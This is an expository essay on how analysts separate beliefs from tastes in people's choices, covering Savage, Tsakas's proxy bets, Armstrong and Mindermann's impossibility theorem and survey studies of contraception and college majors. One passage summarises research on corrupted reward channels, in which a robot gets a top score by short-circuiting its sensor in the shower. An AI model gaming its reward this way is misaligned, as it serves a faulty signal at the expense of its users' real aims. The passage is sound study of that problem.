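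But suppose that if she died, he would enjoy everything half as much. His choices then satisfy all of Savage's conditions, and the method puts his belief in her survival at two thirds. If her death would devastate him so much that money meant nothing to him, the method puts his belief in her death at zero. An observer who wanted his opinion of the operation would be badly misled, and couldn't detect the error from his bets.

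Savage's probability is therefore unique only once we decide which prizes count as constant. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane used two currencies to show that this decision is a convention, in an example that Baccelli retells. Suppose that a euro will be worth one dollar if a certain event happens and half a dollar if it doesn't. A trader doesn't mind whether she wins a prize in euros if the event happens or the same prize if it doesn't. If euros are the constant prize, she gives the event a probability of one half. But a dollar will buy two euros if the event doesn't happen and only one if it does, so she would rather win dollars if it doesn't. If dollars are the constant prize, her probability is one third. Her choices are the same either way, and they give no reason to treat one currency rather than the other as constant.

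The same thing can happen to the householder. Suppose a day of a builder's work costs 100 dollars in a dry year and 300 after a flood. If dollars are the constant prize, her belief that there will be a flood is 10%. If builders' days are the constant prize, it is 25%, because a day's work is worth three times as many dollars after a flood as in a dry year.

Savage admitted to Aumann that the problem was serious, but was willing to accept it "until something better comes along". He also suggested writing the state into the prize, so that 50 dollars after a flood and 50 dollars in a dry year would be different prizes. Baccelli objects that, for the theorem to apply, the chooser would then have to rank options that can't exist, such as one that delivers "50 dollars in a dry year" during a flood.

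### Repairs and the data they need

The economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler proposed asking people for their preferences under probabilities that the analyst supplies. The analyst might ask the householder to suppose that the chance of a flood is 50% and then choose between bets. Her answers would reflect only her tastes, not her own belief about floods. If she would need at least one dollar in a flood to give up a dollar in a dry year, she values the two equally. If she would need about 3.86 dollars, a dollar in a flood is worth 7/27 as much to her as a dollar in a dry year. The analyst can then divide the one ninth from her real bets by 7/27, which gives odds of 3:7, or a belief of 30%.

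This works only if she ranks prizes within each state the same way in her hypothetical and real preferences. The full theorem also requires her to compare prospects with different chances of a flood. For instance, she would have to say whether she prefers a certain flood with 5,000 dollars or a certain dry year with nothing. Nobody could offer her that choice, so the analyst has to rely on what she says.

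Karni also proposed a method that uses real bets. It assumes that utility has an upper limit, and it approximates beliefs more closely as the stakes grow. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, objects that an experimenter would have to pay out enormous sums or use hypothetical bets instead.

Tsakas's own solution is to have people bet on a proxy instead of the state itself. The proxy must be connected with the state, but once a person knows the state, the value of money to her must not depend on the proxy. In one of his examples, the state is whether a woman's paralysed husband recovers, and the proxy is whether he is getting an experimental drug or a placebo, which she doesn't know. She cares very much whether he recovers, but if he does, it makes no difference to her which one he took.

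Another of his proxies, a doctor who may be a charlatan, is easy to adapt to the flood example. Suppose a forecaster has predicted a flood. The householder knows that the forecaster is either an expert or a charlatan whose predictions are pure noise, with a 50% chance of each. The analyst first offers her bets on whether the forecaster is an expert, with payouts only if there is a flood. Since she can win money only in a flood, how much she values money in a flood cancels out. The analyst then offers her similar bets that pay out only in a dry year.

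Suppose her bets put the chance that he is an expert at 80% if there is a flood and 40% if there isn't. Overall, the chance has to be 50%, so her present belief in a flood, x, must satisfy

$$0.8x + 0.4(1-x) = 0.5$$

which gives x = 25%. If there is a flood, the forecaster has a 20% chance of being a charlatan, so the chance of a flood and a charlatan together is 5%. The chance of a charlatan is 50%, so her belief in a flood, supposing that he is one, is 5/50 = 10%. A charlatan's prediction tells her nothing, so 10% is also what she believed before she heard it, and Reading A is right. On Reading B, the same forecast would have led to answers of about 71% and 29%.

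The analyst now knows one of her beliefs outright, the 50%, and can work back from it to the others, whereas with the river gauge he knew only how far the warning should move her belief. This requires data on a few more bets and a probability that she accepts. The analyst must also assume that she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, though Tsakas suggests that further data could correct for it if she doesn't. The riskier assumption is that the forecaster's expertise doesn't affect what money is worth to her. If the forecaster were her husband, she might need money more if he turned out to have no expertise and lost his job. Tsakas accepts that the analyst can't test this assumption, but argues that he can choose a proxy that makes it easy to defend. That seems a real improvement on assuming that she values money equally with or without a flood.

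Repeated evidence can also help. Tsakas describes a method by Jay Lu that uses choices across many independent draws of the same signal. Suppose a siren sounds before 60% of flood years and 20% of dry ones, and the householder buys cover whenever she hears it. If she believes that floods have a 10% chance, she expects the siren in 24% of years. If she believes 30%, she expects it in 32%. How often she buys would indicate which belief she holds, but only if the siren sounds as often as she expects. If the true chance is 30%, she will hear it in about 32% of years whatever she believes, so if she believed 10%, the analyst would wrongly conclude that she had known the odds. Tsakas also says that no one can collect such data on a one-off event.

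### Whether choices could ever be enough

Baccelli argued in 2015 that any complete solution has to use preferences that choices can't reveal, at least for people who can't influence the events in question. His main reason is the rescaling proof. If two readings fit every possible choice, observing more choices can't decide between them. He adds that even Savage's assumption relies on such preferences. If it describes the householder and isn't just a convenience for the analyst, she is indifferent between having 50 dollars in a flood and having 50 dollars in a dry year. Her choices could never show this, because she can't choose whether there is a flood.

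He also imagines someone who wants more money in some states and less in others, and whose caution also varies. He knows of no way to work out this person's beliefs from her choices. This argument is weaker, since someone may yet find one, and he concedes that such a person would be implausible in most economic settings.

His 2019 paper narrows the claim. Suppose a different householder thinks the chance of a flood is between 10% and 30%, and judges each option by whichever figure makes it look worse. She uses 10% when she considers buying flood cover and 30% when she considers selling it. The rescaling that turned 10% into 30% in effect multiplied the probability of a flood by 3 and the probability of a dry year by 7/9. Applying the same rescaling to her other pair, 30% and 70%, gives 90% and 54%, which can't be the probabilities of a flood and a dry year because they add up to 144%. So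 her choices can identify her beliefs, provided that her tastes don't also vary with the option she is considering.

Something similar can happen when people can influence the state, as the economist Jacques Drèze had proposed, because their probabilities also change from one option to another. But Baccelli still holds that if someone maximises expected utility with a single fixed belief, their choices can't identify that belief.

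Tsakas's proxy calls for only a small amendment to Baccelli's conclusion. Recovering the chooser's belief still requires something besides her choices, but it can be an assumption instead of a preference. The proxy uses only bets, and these reveal her belief only if what money is worth to her doesn't depend on the forecaster's expertise, which her choices can't confirm.

To correct a single decision, the analyst may need very little of this. At the true 30% chance of a flood, the cover is worth buying if a dollar after a flood is worth more than 7/12 of a dollar otherwise. Given her bets, this holds exactly when she thought the chance was below 16%. If she says she thought it was about 10%, and the analyst can trust her answer to within five percentage points, he can conclude that she would buy the cover if she knew the true chance.

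## What choices cannot show once mistakes are allowed

So far, the only mistake the householder could make was to have a wrong belief about floods. Given that belief, she always picked the option that served her best. Real people also forget things, give in to temptation and take whatever comes first on a list, and an analyst who allows for such mistakes learns even less from her choices. A rational chooser's bets don't let the analyst separate her beliefs from her tastes, but they do show, for instance, that she prefers more money to less. The analyst can't conclude even this from her choices if she could be making any mistake at all.

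### Any taste fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this in the terms of machine learning. A person's *policy* is the complete list of what she would do in every situation. Her *reward function*, which corresponds to taste, gives a number to each action in each situation. Her *planner* is the process that turns the reward function into the policy, and it includes all her false beliefs, biases and lapses. A planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ together explain a policy $\pi$ when

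$$p(R) = \pi$$

Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward function is. If someone claims that the householder wants to lose money, we can't refute the claim by pointing to the bad bets she turned down, because she might have turned them down whatever she wanted.

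That is a silly explanation, and Armstrong and Mindermann call their own proof trivial. But the gap the proof exposes is worse than the more familiar ones. Doubling every reward also leaves behaviour unchanged, which is harmless because her ranking of the options stays the same. If we have watched someone in only a few situations, she may have tastes we haven't seen yet, but we can keep watching. Here the learner already knows what she would do in every situation, so more watching can't help. To work out how likely she would be to refuse if she wanted money, he must first assign a probability to each planner, and he can't learn those probabilities from her choices.

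### How badly a learner could go wrong

Suppose an AI assistant has to act for her without knowing what she wants. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies a similar problem, in which a robot can't trust the signal that measures how well it is doing. In one example, standing in the shower short-circuits a house robot's sensor and produces the top score. The robot could bake cakes instead, but it can't rule out that the score for cakes is false and the score for showering is correct.

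*Regret* is the amount by which a policy's total reward falls short of the best possible total. Everitt and colleagues prove that if the robot can't rule out any reward function or any distortion of the signal, its worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret any policy could have.

The proof pairs each reward function with its mirror image, which subtracts every reward from 1. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 at each of 100 steps, the best policy would earn 90, the worst would earn 10, and the robot earns 60, which is 30 short of the best. Under the mirror image, the robot earns 40 and the policy that was worst is now best and earns 90, so the robot falls 50 short. The signal could be the same in both cases, so the robot would also act the same. Whatever the robot does, the two shortfalls add up to 80, the gap between the best and worst policies, so one of them must be at least 40.

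In Armstrong and Mindermann's version, the householder's behaviour replaces the unreliable signal. They describe the potential regret as near-maximal in their introduction, though this theorem guarantees only half the maximum. The theorem also bounds the worst case, which matters only if the assistant takes seriously the possibility that the householder wants the opposite of what she seems to want. Most people would dismiss that possibility at once, but only by assuming something about her that they hadn't learned from her choices.

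### Three degenerate explanations

Scientists often have several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a habit known as Occam's razor. It seems natural to do the same here. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it won't work, because some of the simplest explanations of a person's behaviour are useless. They construct three of these, which they call degenerate:

- **The indifferent planner.** The person wants nothing, and her planner produces her policy regardless.
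- **The greedy planner.** The person gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what her policy prescribes and 0 for anything else. Her planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward.
- **The greedy planner with both signs reversed.** The person gets −1 for doing what her policy prescribes and 0 for anything else. Her planner takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward.

Suppose the analyst can vary the price of the householder's flood cover, which still pays 1,000 after a flood. She buys whenever it costs less than 100. Someone who valued money equally with or without a flood, and put the chance of a flood at 10%, would do the same. The table compares that explanation with the three degenerate ones and with its reverse, in which she wants to lose money but always chooses against her wishes. The last column shows when she should buy under each explanation if the true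 chance of a flood is 30%.

| How she chooses | What she wants | When she should buy |
|---|---|---|
| Picks what she expects to serve her best, believing 10% | To have more money | Below 300 |
| Follows her policy regardless (indifferent) | Nothing | It makes no difference |
| Takes the highest immediate reward (greedy) | To do exactly what she does | Below 100 |
| Takes the lowest immediate reward (both signs reversed) | To do anything else | Above 100 |
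| Picks what she expects to serve her worst, believing 10% | To have less money | Above 300 |

All five explanations predict the same purchases. An assistant that adopted the greedy explanation would conclude that she never makes a mistake, and would keep declining the cover at 200 for her. If it adopted the explanation with both signs reversed, it would conclude that she is always wrong. It would then buy the cover at 200, which happens to be the right choice, but refuse the cover at 50.

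### Why simplicity does not exclude them

Armstrong and Mindermann measure how complex an explanation is by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument has three steps.

1. Any planner and reward function that explain her policy can also generate it, since a program need only run the planner on the reward function. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself.
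2. Each degenerate explanation takes only a few lines more than that program. For the indifferent planner, the extra lines tell the computer to ignore the reward function and run the policy. For the greedy planner, they give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy prescribes and pick the action with the highest reward. Reversing the signs takes a few more symbols.
3. The degenerate explanations are therefore close to the shortest possible.

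Reversing the signs works on a sensible explanation too. The program for "she wants to lose money and always chooses against her wishes" is nearly the same length as the shortest program for "she wants money and underestimates floods", so a preference for short programs barely helps distinguish what she wants from its opposite.

Other measures of simplicity do no better. Counting running time as well as length doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring a simple reward function doesn't help either, since the simplest one represents wanting nothing. The greedy planner is very simple, so requiring a simple planner wouldn't exclude it. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three useless explanations. But a learner could then construct another that passes the test by using the indifferent planner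 for some situations and the greedy planner for the rest.

### How much of this is proved

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the single character 0 and every rival is enormously long. Changing languages alters every length by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be as large as we like. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, in which the operations that build the degenerate explanations add at most some small number $c$ to the length. They prove that in such a language the degenerate explanations are within $c$ of the shortest one, and that reversing both signs changes the length by at most $c$. They call their general statements of these results semi-formal because they leave how small $c$ must be to intuition.

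They don't prove that the sensible explanation is longer than the degenerate ones. They offer this as a conjecture, with three arguments that they describe as mostly qualitative:

- A sensible explanation has to describe people's biases in great detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the planner has to include differences like that.
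- People who see the same behaviour disagree about which parts of it are rational. Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways, and people's judgments of their own values can change with the order of the questions.
- Philosophers and economists have looked for a simple way to separate goals from errors for a very long time, and nobody has found one.

The first argument is weak by itself. The sensible explanation may be long, but so is any program that reproduces everything a person does, and the shortest such program might work by computing her real goals and errors. The degenerate explanations would then be slightly longer than the sensible one, because they would have to include it. The second argument is better. If thoughtful observers divide the same behaviour into goals and errors differently, the shortest program is unlikely to match any one of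 their divisions. The third argument provides some evidence, though Armstrong and Mindermann admit that it isn't proof.

This conjecture matters because, under the usual rule for turning length into probability, each extra binary digit halves an explanation's probability. A program ten digits shorter than its rival is therefore about a thousand times as likely. If the sensible explanation were the shortest, being shorter by only a few digits might be enough to pick it out. The proved results limit the size of the gap but don't show which explanation is shorter. So nobody has shown that simplicity is enough to pick out the sensible explanation, though these results don't prove that it can't be.

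### When sensible theories disagree

No economist would seriously propose that the householder wants nothing, or that she wants to do whatever she does, but the same problem arises in choosing between theories that economists do propose.

Bernheim imagines three analysts who agree completely on how people choose. They all think a person discards every option that scores below a threshold on one scale, $u$, then chooses the remaining option that scores highest on another scale, $s$. Suppose the householder is choosing between three insurance policies and the threshold is 5.

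| Insurance policy | $u$ | $s$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 8 |
| B | 6 | 7 |
| C | 9 | 2 |

She discards A and takes B. Norman, the first analyst, thinks that $u$ measures utility and $s$ measures salience, or how strongly an option attracts her attention. On his reading, she took the most eye-catching policy that was good enough and would have been better off with C. Norma thinks that $s$ is utility and $u$ is salience, so the householder took the best policy she noticed and missed A, which was better. Their daughter Felicity thinks that the householder cares about both $u$ and $s$ and struggles to reconcile them, in which case B may be a fair compromise.

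Observing more choices can't settle this, because all three analysts predict the same choices. Bernheim suggests that asking people how satisfied they are might help if their answers followed only one of the two scales, but he expects them to follow both, because attractive options also tend to draw attention.

In Kőszegi and Rabin's example, a pregnant woman predicts that she will give birth without an anaesthetic, and she would choose that now if she could. During labour, she asks for the anaesthetic. Her prediction was clearly wrong, but there are two good explanations for why.

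One theory is *projection bias*, the tendency to underestimate how much our preferences will change when our circumstances do. While she was comfortable, she couldn't appreciate how bad the pain would be. If so, her later choice is better informed, and she should have the anaesthetic. The other theory is that she lacks self-control. She wants to give birth without anaesthetic, but can't hold to her plan once the pain begins. In that case, Kőszegi and Rabin say, the best policy is to commit her to her earlier choice. A doctor who picked the wrong theory would either deny her pain relief she had good reason to want or help her abandon a plan she cared about.

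Kőszegi and Rabin think economists can handle such cases as they do other rival theories, by looking for predictions on which the two differ. Their own work suggests that people misjudge their future tastes if they bet on eating more at a future date when they are hungry at the time of the bet, but then eat according to their hunger on the day. Kőszegi and Rabin know of no self-control problem that would make people's plans depend on their current hunger in this way. Similarly, if women's plans for labour varied with how much pain they were in when asked, this would favour projection bias.

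Even a clear finding of poor self-control might not settle what to do. Bernheim points out that economists usually treat the patient, long-term view as a person's real preference and the impatient one as a bias. Someone could equally hold that happiness comes from living in the moment and that people over-intellectualise when they plan ahead. On that view, the woman should have the anaesthetic under either theory.

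### Cake or death

Kőszegi and Rabin argue that even the standard approach, which assumes that people choose correctly, also relies on assumptions that no choice could test. Suppose a woman always chooses cake over a painful death. An economist would conclude that a government deciding for her should give her cake. But her preferences may depend on which options she has, as well as on which one she gets. She could prefer cake whenever she has a choice, yet prefer death to cake when someone imposes one or the other on her.

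No experiment could rule this out. If we ask her to choose between having cake imposed and having death imposed, both outcomes are available to her again, so we learn from her answer only what she prefers when she has a choice. The economist has to assume that having to choose doesn't change how she ranks the two.

Nobody doubts that assumption in this case. The example shows that analysts who don't allow for mistakes also need assumptions that choices can't test, so needing them doesn't by itself discredit an analysis that allows for mistakes. But some of these assumptions are more plausible than others, so the analyst still has to defend each one he uses. It is much easier to believe that a woman doesn't secretly prefer a painful death than that her request for an anaesthetic was a failure of self-control.

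Armstrong and Mindermann also see "no reason for despair". People constantly judge what others want and what mistakes they make, and they often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers as well as machines, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observing behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a learner with a few simple ones could infer the rest from enough data.

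A rough assumption can be enough when people know their options well. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys methods that infer preferences by treating people as broadly rational. One project it describes used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn which routes travellers prefer, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. But drivers have plenty of practice at choosing routes, whereas the householder may never have seen a flood.

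### What a learner can assume

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet instead of folding. Her call fits two explanations. She may want money and believe her hand is better, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and believe his is better. An observer could ask her what she thinks Bob holds, or watch what she does when she can see his cards. Either would probably settle the matter, but only with a further assumption. Her answer is also behaviour, so it reveals her belief only if she is sincere, and what she does when she can see Bob's cards helps only if she wants the same thing when she can't.

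An analyst may need more than one assumption. Rawat and Rust note that even if the analyst assumes people's beliefs are correct, several reward functions can fit what they do. Everitt and colleagues' positive results all assume that most of the robot's signals are sound, and that some situations, such as being back in the laboratory, may be guaranteed to give a true signal.

How much an analyst can infer also depends on the kind of error he assumes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning which actions serve her best. If the analyst assumes only that her average loss from mistakes shrinks towards zero, he can work out her best action in each situation but, in general, nothing else about her preferences. If he instead assumes *Boltzmann rationality*, which means that she picks better actions more often according to a fixed formula, he can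 estimate her whole reward function with a limit on the error. For example, he can tell how close her second-best action comes to the best from how often she picks it. But to make mistakes in exactly this pattern, she would have to know the value of every action perfectly, so the assumption does not describe the mistakes of people with limited knowledge.

The table lists five kinds of assumption and illustrates each with the householder example. Later sections describe how to apply them, including with algorithms that fit models of error to data.

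| Assumption | What it adds | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrict tastes:** money is worth the same to her with or without a flood | Her bets reveal her belief | A flood changes what she needs money for, or what she can buy with it |
| **Measure beliefs:** the 10% she reports is the belief she acts on | With her belief known, her choices say more about her tastes | She answers carelessly or insincerely, or acts on a different belief when she buys insurance |
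| **Rely on selected choices:** she chooses correctly in some situations, such as after a clear explanation of the odds | The analyst can judge her other choices by these | She still misunderstands, or the situation changes what she wants |
| **Observe informed choosers:** neighbours who know the true odds share her tastes | Their choices show what she would choose if informed | The neighbours are richer or more cautious, or learning about floods changed their tastes |
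| **Specify the error:** she underestimates floods in a known way but otherwise chooses well | The analyst can work back from her choices to her tastes | She makes a different mistake that leads to the same choices |

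## Measuring beliefs with bets and surveys

An analyst can learn much more from the householder's refusal if he already knows how likely she thinks a flood is. He can find out by offering her bets on a flood or by asking her. Bets give her a reason to think before she answers, but the winnings may be worth more or less to her after a flood than in a dry year. A survey question avoids this problem, but she loses nothing by answering carelessly.

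### Betting for a chance at a dollar

Kőszegi and Rabin propose three steps for recovering tastes from mistaken choices:

1. Assume just enough about a person's tastes for her bets to reveal her beliefs. Often it is enough that she prefers more money to less, and that the event she is betting on doesn't change what money is worth to her.
2. Compare her belief with the true probability. If they differ, either she is mistaken or the assumption about her tastes is wrong.
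3. Build a theory of her tastes and her mistake together that also explains her behaviour elsewhere. The analyst will often need to specify when she doesn't make the mistake, because her choices then show her tastes most directly.

Suppose someone can bet on either side of a coin. A correct bet on heads gives her a 55% chance of winning a dollar, while a correct bet on tails gives her only a 45% chance. If she still bets on tails, she presumably thinks tails is more likely.

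To get an exact figure, Kőszegi and Rabin adapt a procedure that Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published in 1964. The analyst asks the householder to name a number q between 0 and 1, and a computer then picks a second number, r, at random from the same range. If r is below q, she bets on a flood and wins a dollar with probability 1 − r if one comes. Otherwise she bets against a flood and wins a dollar with probability r if the year is dry.

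Her best answer is the probability she really gives to a flood, p. Betting on a flood gives her an overall chance of p(1 − r) of winning, and betting against it gives her (1 − p)r. Since

$$p(1-r) > (1-p)\,r \quad\text{exactly when}\quad p > r,$$

she should want to bet on a flood whenever r is below p, and she gets exactly that by naming p. Suppose she believes 10% but says 30%, and the computer picks 0.2. She then has to bet on a flood, with an 8% chance of winning, when betting against it would have given her 18%. Naming too low a number can also only hurt her. If she said 5% and the computer picked 0.07, she would have a 6.3% chance of winning instead of 9.3%.

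The procedure varies a participant's chance of winning a dollar, not the number of dollars she can win. Cautious and reckless people value extra dollars differently, but both prefer a better chance of the same prize, so the analyst doesn't need to know how cautious she is. She does need to understand the rules, which are not easy to explain.

### Fiona and the coin

Kőszegi and Rabin illustrate all three steps with the gambler's fallacy, the error behind the bets on apples and oranges. Suppose the procedure shows that a person gives tails a 50% chance before seeing any flips, 55% after six heads in a row, and 45% after six tails. The coin is fair, so in the last two cases she either is mistaken or has a taste for betting on changes. Kőszegi and Rabin call such a taste "wacky" and conclude that she is mistaken.

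Their character Fiona has these beliefs, and she values a sum of money at its square root, which makes her cautious. Suppose she can have 6.50 for certain or a gamble that pays 1 on heads and 16 on tails. The sure sum is worth √6.50 = 2.55 to her. After six heads, the gamble is worth

$$0.45\times\sqrt{1} + 0.55\times\sqrt{16} = 2.65,$$

so she gambles. With the correct 50%, the gamble would be worth 2.50 and she would take the sure sum.

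| What Fiona has seen | Her chance of tails | Utility of the gamble | Sure sum she values equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flips | 50% | 2.50 | 6.25 |
| Six heads | 55% | 2.65 | 7.02 |
| Six tails | 45% | 2.35 | 5.52 |

An analyst who assumes Fiona knows the coin is fair must conclude that she becomes more willing to take risks after heads and less willing after tails. If he allows for the fallacy, a single taste for money explains all three rows. Kőszegi and Rabin say that he can then identify her preferences as firmly as those of Giles, who has the same taste for money but doesn't commit the fallacy.

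The coin makes this easier than most real cases, because everyone agrees on the true probability and nobody's need for money depends on how it lands. Brad Barber and Terry Odean documented small investors who trade so often that the costs substantially reduce their returns. These investors may overrate the stocks they buy, or they may enjoy trading enough to pay for it. To distinguish these explanations, Kőszegi and Rabin suggest offering the investors bets on whether their new stocks will beat others. If they bet on their own stocks, mistaken beliefs become the better explanation. Kőszegi and Rabin had no data from such bets.

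### When the bettor has something at stake

Even with such data, investors' bets would be harder to interpret than Fiona's. Someone with savings in the stock market will be poorer if it falls, so a dollar will probably matter more to her then. She may bet on a fall even if she thinks one is unlikely, because she would need the money. Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge that their method doesn't work for people who already have a stake in the event.

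The householder has such a stake. If she answers the betting procedure in the way that serves her best, her answer q and her true belief p satisfy

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\text{worth of the prize after a flood}}{\text{worth of the prize in a dry year}}.$$

She names 10% under both Reading A and Reading B, so the procedure can't show whether she underestimates the chance of a flood or values money less after one. If a flood made a dollar worth three times as much, someone who believed 10% would name 25%. A smaller prize wouldn't help, because the distortion depends on the prize's value after a flood relative to its value without one.

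People can also use bets to influence themselves. Suppose someone who would like to exercise more bets each night that she will, but watches television on three nights out of four. She loses most of these bets, but she may know how often she skips exercise and be betting to give herself a reason to do it. If her choice were fully predictable, the analyst could avoid this problem by making the payment too small to affect what she does. When her choice varies from night to night, Kőszegi and Rabin say they have found no way to elicit her belief.

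### Testing which way an answer is wrong

*Identification of misreported beliefs* (Tsakas, 2021) adds a single question that can show whether a stake has pushed someone's answer up or down. The analyst needs to control an action that clearly makes the event more or less likely. If the event is a Democrat winning an election, for example, he could donate to the candidate's campaign. For the householder, suppose he can pay a crew to clear the river channel to make a flood less likely. He offers her a choice between two coin tosses.

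| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Together | She gets 100 dollars and the crew clears the river | Neither |
| Apart | She gets 100 dollars | The crew clears the river |

Either way, she has a 50% chance of the money and a 50% chance of a cleared river. The only difference is whether she gets the money when the river is cleared, which makes a flood less likely, or when it isn't. If money is worth less to her after a flood, she will prefer to get it when the river is cleared, and the formula above implies that her answer understated her belief. If money is worth more to her after a flood, she will prefer to get it when the river isn't cleared, and her answer overstated her belief. If she is indifferent, her answer was accurate.

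Suppose she puts the chance of a flood at 30%, clearing the river would cut it to 20%, and a dollar after a flood is worth 7/27 as much to her as a dollar without one. A prize of 100 dollars is then worth about 85 to her if the crew clears the river and 78 if it doesn't, so she chooses "together". The analyst only needs to know that clearing the river helps, not how much.

The test shows the direction of the error but not its size. If the householder names 10% and then chooses "apart", she must believe less than 10% and value money more after a flood, so she would certainly buy the cover at the true 30%. If she chooses "together", she could believe anything above 10%. In that case, whether she would buy depends on whether her belief is below 16%, which the test can't show. An indifferent person also has to pick one of the two, so the analyst would need to check whether a small bonus changes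 her choice before concluding that she had misreported.

The action must not matter to the respondent in ways that change what the prize is worth to her. For example, Tsakas warns against using lobbying the editor as the action when testing an economist's belief that a journal will accept her paper, if she has ethical objections to lobbying. The analyst should also pay for only one of the two tasks, chosen at random, so that the respondent can't use one to insure against the other. The test assumes that she gave the answer that served her best, so it can't detect an answer that was wrong because she misunderstood the procedure or guessed.

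### The case for asking

Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, argues that economists should ask people for their probabilities. Economists usually assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people know the true probabilities, and infer only people's tastes from their choices. Manski thinks this practice has contributed to a crisis of credibility, because researchers often can't defend the assumption.

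Manski uses the ultimatum game to show that people with different preferences can make the same choice because their beliefs differ. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects. If she rejects, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that they care about fairness. A selfish proposer might also offer half if he thinks the chance of acceptance equals the share he offers. With 100 dollars to divide, offering 40 would bring him 60 × 0.4 = 24 dollars on average, and offering 50 would bring him 25, which is the most he can expect. Manski combines two preferences, one selfish and one fair-minded, with three beliefs about the chance of acceptance. Four of the six combinations lead to an even split, and in two of those four the proposer is selfish.

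Manski also asks how people could learn the true probabilities. A student deciding whether to go to college needs to know how much a degree will add to her earnings, but labour economists with far more data still disagree about that. They have also disagreed about what students believe. Richard Freeman assumed that male students expected to earn the average for earlier graduates in the same subject, while Robert Willis and Sherwin Rosen assumed that students knew how their earnings would depend on their own ability. If students ignore their ability when forecasting their earnings, a researcher who assumes that they consider it may conclude that they don't care about earnings.

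Similar errors have occurred with real data. *Expectations Data in Structural Microeconomic Models* (Koşar and O'Dea, 2022) describes a study by Wang in which smokers underestimated how much smoking would shorten their lives. They appeared much less patient when the model used accurate expectations than when it used their own. In another study, Kapor and colleagues surveyed families in a US school district where parents could gain by ranking schools strategically but often misjudged their chances of admission. Using the parents' stated beliefs, the researchers found that families would be better off under a system that gave them no reason to rank strategically. A planner who assumed that the parents' beliefs were correct would have concluded that the change would make families worse off.

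To use survey answers in calculating expected utility, an analyst needs them to be probabilities. If a young person says what work she will be doing at 30, she may be naming the most likely job, but the analyst can't tell whether she thinks its chance is 40% or 95%. The US Health and Retirement Study instead asks people for the "percent chance" that they will live to 75 or more.

### Correcting beliefs about pregnancy

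Economists often combine stated beliefs with choices using a *structural model*, a set of equations for how people decide. The analyst enters each person's beliefs about what each option will lead to, then estimates how much weight people must give each outcome to have chosen as they did. These weights represent their tastes. The analyst can then correct a belief, keep the weights, and calculate what people would choose.

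In *Pill, Patch, or Shot?*, Delavande (2008) applied this approach to contraception. She asked women how likely they thought outcomes such as pregnancy or a sexually transmitted disease were with each method, and combined their answers with data on the methods they used. Effectiveness, protection against disease and a partner's disapproval mattered most to their choices. In her earlier working paper, *Pill, Patch or Shot?*, she reported that the women's expectations were accurate on average but varied widely. Assuming that every woman held the correct belief would therefore have misrepresented what many of them believed.

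Of the 100 women Delavande analysed, 97 already used modern contraception, so she could learn little about why women go without it. Miller, de Paula and Valente studied that question in southern Mozambique in *Subjective expectations and demand for contraception* (2025). They interviewed women who were married or living with a partner and didn't want a child in the next two years. The women first practised on familiar events, such as going to the market in the next two days or two weeks, then used dried beans on a grid to show how many chances out of 20 they gave each outcome.

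Studies estimate that sexually active women who use no contraception have, on average, an 85% chance of becoming pregnant within a year. Forty per cent of respondents underestimated their own risk. According to the model, fully correcting their beliefs would raise contraceptive use by 6.7 percentage points among these women and by 2.7 points overall. Removing every cost, wait and shortage would raise it by only 1.1 points. Most women also greatly underestimated how well hormonal methods work, but correcting that belief would make almost no difference to use. The analyst therefore needs to know how much a belief affects the decision as well as how wrong it is.

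Miller and colleagues then checked the model by telling the women that, on average, 17 out of 20 who use no method become pregnant within a year. Those who had put their own risk below 85% raised their estimate by an average of 23.5 points, and the share who intended to use contraception in future rose by 4.4 points. For a change in belief of that size, the model predicts a 4.8-point rise in actual use. This is close to the observed rise in intentions, although intending to use contraception at some point is easier than using it.

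The correction also depends on the average applying to these women. Someone who rarely has sex may have good reason to think her risk is lower. Miller and colleagues answer that women moved their estimates strongly towards the average after hearing it, which suggests that most had been wrong about the general risk rather than relying on private knowledge. This inference is reasonable for the group, but it doesn't show that 85% is right for any particular woman.

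### Students' earnings and majors

Wiswall and Zafar (2011), in *Determinants of College Major Choice*, also changed people's beliefs during a survey, but used the changes to estimate tastes. They surveyed New York University undergraduates in 2010, with a final sample of 488. For each of four groups of majors, and for dropping out, students estimated what they would earn, how able they would be, and how likely that outcome was. They then saw the true average earnings of graduates in each group and answered again.

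Many students had badly misjudged graduates' earnings. On average, students overestimated the earnings of women with economics or business degrees by 31% and those of men with the same degrees by 17%.

At first, students seemed to care a great deal about pay. Those who expected to earn 1% more in a major, relative to the humanities, had about 1.6% higher odds of choosing it. But students who like economics may also expect to earn more from it, so some of the apparent effect of pay may come from liking the subject. Wiswall and Zafar therefore compared each student's answers before and after the information. How much a student liked each subject should not have changed in those few minutes, so it should drop out of the comparison. The figure fell to 0.15%, or to about 0.28% when they excluded students who had revised their expected earnings by more than $50,000. The 0.15% estimate is too imprecise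 to rule out zero by the usual standards, but it is clearly much smaller than 1.6%.

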